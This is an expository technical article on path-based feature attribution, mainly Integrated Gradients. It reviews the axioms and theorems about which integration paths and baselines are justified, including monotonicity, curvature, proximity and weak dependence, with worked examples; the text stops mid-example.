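# Desired properties of integration paths in path-based attribution: monotonicity, low curvature, proximity and weak dependence

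## Attribution along a path, and the conditions proposed for the path

Feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features. Given a photograph and a classifier's score for the class "dog", an attribution method returns a number for each pixel, positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. A feature can also be a word in a sentence or an atom in a molecule. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied such scores to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, where a specialist can check whether the highlighted pixels coincide with lesions.

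Attribution scores depend on choices that users of a method seldom see. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no method is free of assumptions. The choices they list include the reference input, against which a method compares the prediction, and the path from the reference to the actual input. In path-based attribution, the model, the reference and the path completely determine the scores.

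### Why a single gradient fails

For a linear model F(x) = w·x + b, practitioners have long used the products wᵢxᵢ to see what drove a prediction. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, so its gradient is the natural substitute for them. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly.

Saturation is a flat stretch of the model's output where gradients vanish although the features there matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score gives no credit to the only feature, although that feature accounts for the entire output.

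A baseline x′ is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. Attribution then divides F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline, among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal of its own.

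The method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, so it counts steep stretches that the gradient at the input alone would miss. In the example above, the slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 until x = 1 and 0 afterwards, so the feature receives a total attribution of 1. A path starting from 1.5 would give it 0, because the function is flat from there to the input.

### The path integral and completeness

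Let γ(t) be a path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path attribution of feature i is

Φᵢ(γ) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

Each small step along the path adds to a feature's attribution the model's sensitivity to that feature multiplied by the change in the feature's value. Steps where the value doesn't change add nothing, however sensitive the model is to the feature.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, is the special case of the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Every feature then moves at constant speed, and the movement comes out of the integral as a factor:

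IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Because of that factor, a black baseline gives every black pixel in an image of a blackbird a score of zero, even though those pixels make up the bird (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*). In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over finitely many points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of its value.

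Path attributions have a property called completeness: the scores add up to the difference in output between input and baseline. The proof is one application of the chain rule,

Σᵢ Φᵢ(γ) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(γ(t)) · (dγ/dt) dt = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) F(γ(t)) dt = F(x) − F(x′).

The chain rule must hold at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks have kinks, which a path can cross at isolated points without difficulty, but if the path runs along a kink, the gradient is undefined for a whole stretch of the integral.

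The proof does not depend on the shape of γ. A small example shows how much freedom this leaves in dividing the output between the inputs. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the attributions must sum to 1. The partial derivatives are ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂F/∂x₂ = x₁.

- On the straight line, γ(t) = (t, t), both derivatives equal t and each feature collects ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. The attribution is (1/2, 1/2).
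- Moving x₁ first, the path runs along the bottom edge of the square, where x₂ = 0 and feature 1 collects nothing. It then climbs the right edge, where x₁ = 1 and feature 2 collects 1. The attribution is (0, 1).
- Moving x₂ first reverses the roles, and the attribution is (1, 0).

All three attributions sum to 1, so they all satisfy completeness. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one path to another, even though the last two attributions each give all the credit to a different feature.

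*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) states that the baseline sets the total to be explained, and that with both endpoints fixed, the path can only move credit from one feature to another. The path affects attributions only when the model contains interactions between features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, F(x) = b + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ), each feature's attribution is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) on any path.

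Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) use Stokes's theorem to compare paths in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. By their argument, with two features, the difference in a feature's score between two paths is, up to sign, the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between them. For F = x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the area between the diagonal and either edge path is 1/2, so each feature gains or loses 1/2 when the path switches from the diagonal to an edge path.

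Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line partly by appealing to symmetry. The two features play the same role in x₁x₂ and have the same values, so they should get the same score, which rules out either edge route on its own. But the average of the two edge routes is also symmetric, and here it gives the same (1/2, 1/2). This average over all orders of moving the features is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The two methods differ on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight line gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value throughout, while the average over orders gives 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

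### The conditions on the list

The basic axioms do not determine which path to use, so researchers have proposed further conditions. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) lists three of them as desirable path features, with brief reasons, as part of its argument for a method that finds a baseline by perturbing the input slightly.

- Proximity: the baseline should lie close to the input, because a smooth transition from absent to present features is implausible when the two are far apart.
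- Low curvature: the model's gradient should change slowly along the path, because the numerical sum then approximates the integral with fewer steps and small perturbations disturb the scores less.
- Monotonicity: the model's confidence in the class should never fall on the way from a featureless baseline to the full input, because the path is supposed to add evidence for that class.

Choi and colleagues support the intuition for low curvature with an error bound. They justify proximity by weak dependence, a property from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into connected regions, and on each region the network computes one linear function w·x + b with its own w and b. An attribution has weak dependence if it is constant within each region and depends only on that region's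 w and b. The plain gradient has this property because it equals w throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no vector of feature scores can in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, which they define more broadly than as a sum. Choi and colleagues take the exception to be a baseline in the same region as the input, and this is their formal reason for keeping the two close.

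Choi and colleagues always integrate along a straight line, so for a given input they can choose only the baseline. Their three conditions on the path are therefore in effect conditions on the baseline. Other researchers keep the baseline fixed and curve the path, and in their work conditions with the same wording can require something quite different.

### Names that cover more than one condition

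"Monotone", "curvature" and "near" each have at least two meanings in this literature. Separate names avoid the confusion:

| Term | Exact condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-monotone path | Each γᵢ(t) only rises, only falls or stays put | The path |
| Output-monotone path | F(γ(s)) ≤ F(γ(t)) whenever s ≤ t | The path and the model |
| Low curvature of the path | γ bends little; a straight line has curvature zero | The path |
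| Low curvature of the model | The second derivatives of F (its Hessian matrix H) are small along γ | The model, and where the path runs |
| Proximity | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε for a chosen bound ε | The two endpoints |
| Closeness to data | Every γ(t) resembles inputs on which the model was trained | The path and the data |
| Weak dependence | The scores are constant within a linear region and depend only on its w and b | The attribution and the model |

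Lundstrom and colleagues use "monotone" in the feature sense. They infer that Sundararajan and colleagues did too, who speak of paths that interpolate monotonically but leave the requirement out of their formal definition. Choi and colleagues use the word in the output sense. Neither property implies the other. The straight line from 0 to 3 is feature-monotone, but for F(x) = (x − 1)² the output falls from 1 to 0 before it rises to 4. Conversely, if F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and x₁ rises steadily along a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while x₂ goes up to 1 and back down, the output never falls but the second feature reverses direction.

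With curvature the confusion is harder to spot, because both kinds affect how the output changes along the path. Differentiating F(γ(t)) twice gives

d²F(γ(t))/dt² = (dγ/dt)ᵀ H (dγ/dt) + ∇F · (d²γ/dt²).

The first term comes from the curvature of the model. The second comes from bending of the path and changes of speed along it, so it is zero on a straight line travelled at constant speed. A straight segment in input space has no curvature, so the low "geodesic path curvature" that Choi and colleagues claim for their method can only refer to the curve that the segment traces on the graph of the model's output. That curve bends only because the model is curved.

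Choosing a path that avoids high model curvature can make the path itself more curved. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Guided Integrated Gradients, a method that at each step moves the features with the smallest gradients, as avoiding high-curvature regions. The method avoids the model's curvature by bending the path. The description also conflates gradient with curvature. A small gradient does not guarantee small curvature; x², for example, has gradient 0 and second derivative 2 at the origin.

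"Near" can mean near the input, which is proximity, or near realistic data. For example, a different photograph from the training set is realistic but far from the input, while the input plus a tiny adversarial perturbation (a change crafted to mislead the model) is close to the input but may resemble nothing in the data. Ward and colleagues are concerned with the second meaning when they favour the straight line over the edge routes. They argue that the edge routes stray further from the training data, into regions where the model had little data to learn from. But *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, integrating along the straight line from an all-zero baseline made attributions worse, because part of the line lies outside the distribution of real inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against adversarial baselines because artefacts of the baseline can then show up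 in the attributions.

### What counts as evidence for a condition

Four kinds of evidence bear on these conditions, and they support claims of different strength. One is proof, which covers every model and input that meets its assumptions. Completeness is the standard example. Sarpong and Commey point out that it is a theorem about the method, so no choice of dataset or architecture can overturn it. A proof does not establish whether trained networks satisfy its assumptions or whether the property is desirable.

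Constructed examples are small functions, like x₁x₂, whose scores can be worked out by hand. One example in which two conditions conflict refutes the claim that they are always compatible, but it does not show how often they conflict in a network trained on photographs.

Benchmarks compare complete methods on trained networks, most often by insertion and deletion scores, which both use the pixel ranking from an attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the insertion score by restoring the pixels of a blurred copy of the image in batches, from the highest-ranked down, and recording the class score after each batch. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, and a higher value is better because the most important pixels should bring the class back quickly. The deletion score uses the intact image and sets its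 pixels to zero in the same order, so a lower value is better.

These scores also depend on a reference, because something has to replace the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 images, using a standard image classifier, and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. The effect appears even in a linear model. Setting feature i to zero lowers w·x by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking of features depends on these products, which favours Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. If random noise is added to the feature instead, the output changes by wᵢ times the noise, so the best ranking depends only on the weights, which favours the plain gradient.

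Insertion rankings were steadier in the same experiments, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score accrued while the images were still far from realistic. A method therefore scores better the faster it gets the image out of that state. Sundararajan and colleagues had already turned to axioms in 2017 because they could find no empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of altering the image. A better insertion score is stronger evidence that a ranking does well on this test than that it reflects how the model treats real photographs.

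A benchmark also compares methods that differ in several respects at once. A method that replaces a black baseline with noise and a straight line with a curve has changed two things, and if its score improves, either could be responsible. A controlled ablation changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Kavak and Wachinger set this up by writing any path as a straight chord between its endpoints plus a deviation from it:

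γ(t) = (1 − t)x′ + tx + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0.

Setting ξ to zero straightens the path without changing the baseline, so any change in the scores comes from the path's shape. Such an experiment can isolate a cause where a benchmark cannot, but it usually relies on the same insertion and deletion scores and so has the same weaknesses.

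## What is proved about paths on which each feature moves one way

Path attribution goes back to the economic problem of splitting a joint cost. Suppose several users share a facility, user i demands xᵢ, and meeting all the demands costs F(x). One way to split the bill is to raise the demands gradually from zero to x and charge each user for the cost added by increases in their own demand. The order and relative speed of the increases define a path, and different paths produce different bills. A cost-sharing method is additive if the bill for two costs combined is the sum of the two separate bills. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive methods are sums of path methods. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, in which all demands grow in proportion.

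Demands never fall along Friedman's paths, so all of these paths are feature-monotone. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on Friedman's result when they claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness and three further axioms:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Dummy: a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero.
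- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Their formal definition omits monotonicity. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that this matters because paths that double back also satisfy all four axioms, but Friedman's theorem doesn't cover those paths.

### What a detour does to the scores

Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1). Only x₁ changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line x₂ stays at 1, so the attribution is (1, 0). Now let the path take a detour through some height h:

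- From (0, 1) to (0, h), only x₂ moves. Its partial derivative is x₁ = 0, so it collects nothing.
- From (0, h) to (1, h), only x₁ moves. Its partial derivative is x₂ = h, so it collects h.
- From (1, h) to (1, 1), x₂ returns to 1. Its partial derivative is now x₁ = 1, so it collects 1 − h.

The attribution is (h, 1 − h), which sums to 1 for every h, as completeness requires. With h = 2 it is (2, −1). The second feature gets a negative score even though it starts and ends at 1 and raising either feature never lowers F at any point on this path. Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which yields (1, −1) although F is zero at both ends.

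With h = 0 the attribution is (0, 1), so the only feature that changed gets a score of zero. This violates sensitivity, another axiom from the 2017 paper, which requires that if the input and baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity, and Sarpong and Commey repeat this in their survey. They argue that if only one feature changed, the whole difference in output must go to it. That is correct only if the unchanged features get zero. A feature-monotone path guarantees this, because a feature that can move in only one direction and must end where it started cannot move at all. On a detour the unchanged feature moves away and back, and the output can change by different amounts on the two trips.

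### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to exclude detours. They call F non-decreasing from x′ to x if F never falls along any feature-monotone path from x′ to x. This condition applies throughout the box between the two points, so it is much stronger than requiring the output to rise along one chosen path. When F meets it, the axiom requires that no feature get a negative score. The idea is that if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature can have contributed negatively.

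Every feature-monotone path satisfies the axiom. If F is non-decreasing from x′ to x, then ∂F/∂xᵢ is non-negative for features that rise and non-positive for features that fall, so the product of ∂F/∂xᵢ and dγᵢ/dt is never negative. The detour with h = 2 breaks the axiom. The detour with h = 0 satisfies it for x₁x₂ but breaks it for x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is also non-decreasing on the unit square and gets the scores (1, −1).

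### Four axioms that force an average over monotone paths

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state the repaired theorem for real-analytic models, meaning models that equal a convergent power series around every point. For an attribution method A on such models, two statements are equivalent:

1. A satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity.
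2. For each input and baseline, A is an average of path attributions over feature-monotone paths, with weights that depend on the two endpoints but not on the model.

Checking that such averages satisfy the axioms is easy. The proof of the converse reduces the problem to Friedman's setting, where costs never fall, the baseline is zero and nobody pays a negative share. None of these conditions holds for neural networks in general.

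The proof first shows that the attribution depends only on the model's values in the box between baseline and input. Suppose two models G and H agree on that box. Their difference is zero there, so G − H and H − G both count as non-decreasing, and by the new axiom both get non-negative scores. By linearity, the scores of one are the negatives of the other's, so all of them are zero and G and H have the same attribution. This step alone excludes the detour with h = 2, whose scores depend on the model at height 2, outside the box. The proof then shifts and reflects the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and every coordinate of the input is non-negative.

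The model may still decrease in places, but its gradient is bounded on the box, so adding a linear function c·x with large enough coefficients makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then expresses the attribution of the sum as an average over monotone paths. Dummy and completeness fix the scores of the linear part at cᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and every path gives it these same scores. Linearity allows us to subtract them, which leaves the original model's attribution as an average over the same monotone paths.

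No comparable theorem has been proved without non-decreasing positivity. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that methods satisfying the remaining axioms are averages over paths of any shape, provided the path lengths are bounded, but left the question open. The bound is necessary because an average over increasingly long paths may not converge. For example, for x₁x₂ on the unit square, a path that circles the boundary n times before following the diagonal gives attributions of (1/2 + n, 1/2 − n).

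The theorem gives a good reason to prefer monotone paths if one accepts the new axiom, which is plausible for input features but less so inside a network. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the activation of an internal neuron can rise and fall as the input moves along a straight line. A standard way of attributing the output to neurons integrates along this kind of path, and they take this as a sign that non-monotone paths have uses.

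### What singles out the straight line

Many methods satisfy the four axioms. Integrated Gradients puts all the weight on one path, while the Shapley value spreads it evenly over the paths that move the features one at a time, in every possible order.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that, among methods that use a single path, only the one that uses the straight line preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal scores whenever they have the same baseline value and the same input value and swapping them never changes the model's output. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that if two features have the same baseline and input values and the path is strictly monotone, then the path gives them equal scores for every model that is symmetric in them if and only if their values are equal at every point on the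 path.

Their picture for x₁x₂ shows why. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), feature 1 is credited with ∫ x₂ dx₁, the area under the path, and feature 2 with the area above it. If x₁ > x₂ along the way, the path lies below the diagonal and feature 1 gets less. A path might later cross the diagonal and make up the difference, so the proof uses a model that equals x₁x₂ only during one stretch where x₁ > x₂. The model is constant before and after that stretch. Because the path is monotone, it cannot return to the region where the model varies and even out the scores.

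This falls short of the 2017 claim, because symmetry says nothing about features with different endpoints. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the path

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

on the unit square. Features with the same endpoints move together, so symmetry holds. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), however, x₁ = t and x₂ = t^(1/4)/2. The attribution is (0.4, 0.1), whereas the straight line gives (0.25, 0.25). They also tried a stronger axiom, under which swapping two features in both the input and the baseline must swap their scores, and found a bent path that satisfies that too. Lerma and Lucas, who had constructed a similar counterexample, call theirs artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

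The missing condition is affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change and the model is adjusted to match. For example, a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that uses one monotone path for each pair of endpoints, preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance.

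Given the symmetry result, the proof is short. If every feature changes, we can choose units that make the baseline (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1). By scale invariance, we can replace the path between the original endpoints with a stretched copy of the path between these two corners. All features now start at 0 and end at 1, so by symmetry they must move together along the diagonal, which stretches to a straight line between the original endpoints. A feature that doesn't change between the endpoints stays constant on any monotone path and gets zero attribution.

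The Shapley value also preserves symmetry and doesn't depend on units. The theorem excludes it only because it averages over many paths, while the theorem requires a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this requirement on the grounds that a single path takes less computation, a practical reason that has no bearing on which explanation is more accurate.

They also have results that do not assume a path. One replaces symmetry with proportionality. This axiom requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values if the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. Together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance, it leaves only Integrated Gradients. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives (9, 18) and the Shapley value gives (10, 17), so proportionality rules out the Shapley value. But Lundstrom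 and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for features of a model, and they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. The theorems can justify the straight line only to a user who has a reason to want proportionality or a single path.

### Paths that depend on the model's gradients

All these theorems assume that the path depends on the endpoints and not on the model. They therefore don't cover methods that use the model's gradients to choose the path, such as Guided Integrated Gradients, even if the path is monotone. Such methods generally violate linearity, because two models and their sum may each get a different path. They can also violate affine scale invariance. For example, switching a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius multiplies its partial derivative by 1.8, which can change which feature has the smallest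 gradient and therefore moves next.

Sources disagree about whether Guided Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry. Sarpong and Commey state that it does not, because the path depends on the gradient landscape. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a proof that the method preserves symmetry. *IG2* (2024) restates the condition behind the proof, which is that the symmetric features must have equal values at every point of the path.

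Whether the condition holds depends on how the method treats ties. In a symmetric model, two features with equal values have equal gradients. A rule that always moves tied features together keeps them equal, so they get equal scores. A method can therefore depend on gradients and still preserve symmetry.

Suppose the rule moves one feature at a time and breaks ties by index. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients start at zero, so x₁ moves first. This makes the gradient in x₂ positive but leaves the gradient in x₁ at zero. Because the rule favours small gradients, it keeps moving x₁ until x₁ reaches 1. The attributions are (0, 1), so the arbitrary tie-break decides which feature gets all the credit.

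Such a rule can be unstable even without ties. It moves x₁ first from the baseline (0.001, 0) and gives the attributions (0, 1), but it moves x₂ first from (0, 0.001) and gives (1, 0). Symmetry preservation allows this because the two features no longer share a baseline value, but few users would want a difference of 0.001 to reverse the explanation.

### Steps that need care for ReLU networks

ReLU networks have kinks, so they are not real-analytic, and several of the arguments above need repair. The 2017 proof of completeness assumed only that the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is too weak even in one dimension. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions,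 whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. ReLU networks satisfy this condition on any bounded box.

The Lipschitz condition guarantees a gradient at almost every point of the input space, but a path can still run along points where the gradient doesn't exist. Lerma and Lucas therefore also require a gradient at almost every point of the path. They give the example of max(x₁, x₂), which has neither partial derivative at any point on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

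Software will still return attributions in this case. Under the common convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is zero, they are (0, 1) if the function is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) if it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both expressions compute the same function, so implementation invariance fails on this path, although it holds wherever the gradient exists.

The theorem about averages extends to ReLU networks under a similar condition. The method must be defined for the network, and almost every path in the average must be on the kinks only during a set of times of total length zero. To prove this, Lundstrom and colleagues construct smooth functions whose partial derivatives in feature i lie just below those of the network, use non-decreasing positivity to show that the network's score is at least as large as the scores of these functions, and take the limit. Approximating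 from above gives the opposite inequality.

Another way to check a result is to smooth the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the Integrated Gradients of the smoothed networks converge to those of the original, provided almost all of the straight-line path avoids a set of measure zero around the kinks.

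### Unchanged features get no credit

Kavak and Wachinger sort path methods into three geometric classes. They use "coordinate-monotone" for the paths called feature-monotone above. A straight line is a special case, in which all features follow the same schedule.

| Class | Position of feature i at time t | Score if xᵢ = x′ᵢ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at any speed | x′ᵢ + s(t)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), with one schedule s for all features | Always 0 | Integrated Gradients |
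| Coordinate-monotone | x′ᵢ + λᵢ(t)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where each λᵢ only rises, from 0 to 1 | Always 0 | Guided Integrated Gradients; averages over random schedules |
| Unconstrained curve | Anything that joins the endpoints | Can be non-zero | Gradually sharpening a blurred image; paths from image generators |

Changing the speed along a straight line doesn't change the scores, because the path integral doesn't depend on speed. Giving each feature its own one-way schedule can change the scores, but the path stays inside the box between baseline and input. An unconstrained curve can leave the box or double back inside it.

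The zeros in the table result from monotonicity. With a black baseline, the blackbird's black pixels get no credit, however the schedules are arranged. An average of zeros is zero, so the Shapley value also gives these pixels no credit. By the theorem on averages, neither does any other method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. To give black pixels credit, a method must use a different baseline or violate one of these axioms.

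Kavak and Wachinger call this "baseline blindness" and blame the choice of baseline. Their view has merit, because a pixel that is the same in the baseline and the input did not contribute to the change in output between them. A black image, for example, is a poor way to represent the absence of a black bird. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2), and the straight line from (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output depends on x₁ just as much in the second case, but x₁ is already 1 in the baseline, so the comparison cannot measure its effect.

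Bending the path is a doubtful alternative. In the detour above, the unchanged feature gets 1 − h, which can be any number depending on the height of the detour. The credit an unchanged pixel gets from a curved path likewise depends on the values the pixel takes along the way, and that route would need its own justification.

Still, replacing the baseline only changes which pixels get no credit. A white baseline gives none to white pixels, and a grey one none to grey pixels. On a straight line, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ also shrinks the scores of pixels close to the baseline, unless their gradients are large enough to compensate. Averaging over several baselines helps more, since a pixel that matches one of them will usually differ from others. Kavak and Wachinger use random noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution and clipped to the range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). About 16% of the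 values for a colour channel are clipped to −1, so a single noise baseline can still give no credit to part of the bird, but an average over many will rarely leave any of it without credit.

Changing the baseline also changes the total to be explained, so the black pixels may get credit they lacked before, but that credit belongs to a different comparison.

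## What is proved about weak dependence and nearby baselines

The baseline determines which comparison the scores explain. Choi and colleagues ask for a baseline close to the input, and they rely on the impossibility theorem of Srinivas and Fleuret, which is not about paths or distances. Deriving a rule about distance from that theorem requires two further assumptions, neither of which is true in general. The first is that a baseline in the input's linear region gives Integrated Gradients weak dependence, and the second is that a baseline close to the input lies in that region.

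### Two notions of importance

A saliency map S(x) gives one number for each of the D features and depends on the model F and the input x. Path attributions and the plain gradient are both saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret call a feature locally important if changing it changes the output a lot, and globally important if it contributes a lot to the output.

Weak dependence is a local condition. It requires the map to be constant on each linear region Uᵢ, an open connected set where F(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and to depend there only on wᵢ and bᵢ. Two separate regions with the same weights and bias may still have different maps. The plain gradient meets this condition, and so do guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which alter how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs.

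Completeness is their global condition. It is much looser than the usual sum rule and only requires that the map contain enough information to recover the output. There must be a function φ, the same for all models, such that

φ(S(x), x) = F(x).

In the version with a baseline x₀, φ also takes x₀ and the map S₀(x₀) as inputs, and must return F(x) − F(x₀). Integrated Gradients meets this requirement because φ can add up the scores. But for linear models without a bias, the plain gradient also meets it, with φ(S, x) = S·x, even though its entries do not add up to the output.

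Because the definition of completeness is loose, the impossibility result rules out more maps, but a map it does not rule out may be complete only in this loose sense.

### The proof counts parameters

The proof considers all piecewise-linear functions on a fixed set of regions. On region Uᵢ, such a function has D + 1 parameters, which are the D weights in wᵢ and the bias bᵢ. By weak dependence, the map on Uᵢ is a function of these parameters. The map has only D entries, so two models with different parameters on Uᵢ must share a map there. Completeness then requires φ(S, x) to equal both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ at every x in Uᵢ. But two linear functions that agree on an open set have the same weights and bias, which contradicts the choice of models with different parameters.

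A baseline in another region Uⱼ doesn't help. The difference F(x) − F(x₀) then involves 2D + 1 quantities (the two weight vectors and bᵢ − bⱼ), while the maps at the input and the baseline have 2D entries in total.

For example, take the one-feature models ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with baseline 0 and input 3. Both have gradient 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first model's output rises by 2 and the second's by 1, so no φ can recover the rise from the gradients and the two points alone. The rise also depends on the position of the kink, which is set by the bias.

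The counting step needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. One number can encode two, for example by interleaving their decimal digits, so a map with D entries could in principle store D + 1 parameters. Such a map would satisfy both conditions without explaining anything. The proof works if the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, because the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that no continuous function from D + 1 dimensions to D is one-to-one.

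For the usual sum rule with a fixed baseline, a shorter argument needs neither counting nor continuity. If the scores are constant within a region, their sum is constant too. Completeness makes this sum equal to F(x) − F(x′), so F must be constant within the region and its weights there must all be zero. Weak dependence and completeness therefore conflict in every region where F varies with the input. This holds for any fixed baseline, including one in the same region as the input.

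Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result, that a local version of the dummy axiom conflicts with completeness. Under this version, if the output does not depend on a feature anywhere near a point, the feature must get a score of zero near that point. Their counterexample is a model that jumps from 0 to 1 when x₁ reaches 0. The model is flat away from the jump, so the local axiom forces all scores there to be zero, but completeness requires them to sum to 1 if the baseline is on the other side. The saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives the same contradiction without a jump.

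### The exceptions, and scores for biases

The supplement to Srinivas and Fleuret's paper lists cases in which their argument produces no contradiction:

- The network has no biases.
- The model is linear everywhere, or the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

They call these corner cases. When x and x₀ lie on the same linear piece, the biases cancel and F(x) − F(x₀) = w·(x − x₀), so the D numbers in the gradient are enough to recover the difference. This exception applies only to the definition with a baseline, because recovering F(x) itself requires the bias even for a linear model.

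In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by k > 0 multiplies every neuron's value by k, so F(kx) = kF(x). Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives F(x) = ∇F(x)·x, so the gradient at x is again enough to divide F(x) among the input features.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own remedy is to give scores to the biases as well. If we treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, the enlarged network has no biases, and the same identity yields

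F(x) = ∇ₓF(x)·x + ∇_b F(x)·b.

They define full-gradients as the input gradient together with the product of each bias and its gradient. For a network with B biases, this gives D + B numbers. These numbers are constant within a linear region, and together with x they recover the output exactly, so full-gradients satisfy both conditions. They also need no baseline. In practical networks, some biases are implicit, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

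The drawback is that part of the explanation no longer refers to the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full-gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the outer bias, and the only feature still gets a gradient of zero. A score for a bias may not help a user who wants to know which pixels mattered.

For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also propose FullGrad, which turns the bias terms into images, resizes them and adds them to an image of the input term. The result is still a saliency map with D entries, so the theorem applies. They acknowledge that the map cannot satisfy both conditions.

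### An example in which the ranking changes but the weights do not

To show what the conflict means for Integrated Gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function with three cases:

- x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1
- 3x₁ + x₂ if both features exceed 1
- 0 otherwise

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (a, a), with a > 1. The straight line has weights (1, 3) up to the point (1, 1) and weights (3, 1) from there on, so the scores are

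(1 + 3(a − 1), 3 + (a − 1)) = (3a − 2, a + 2).

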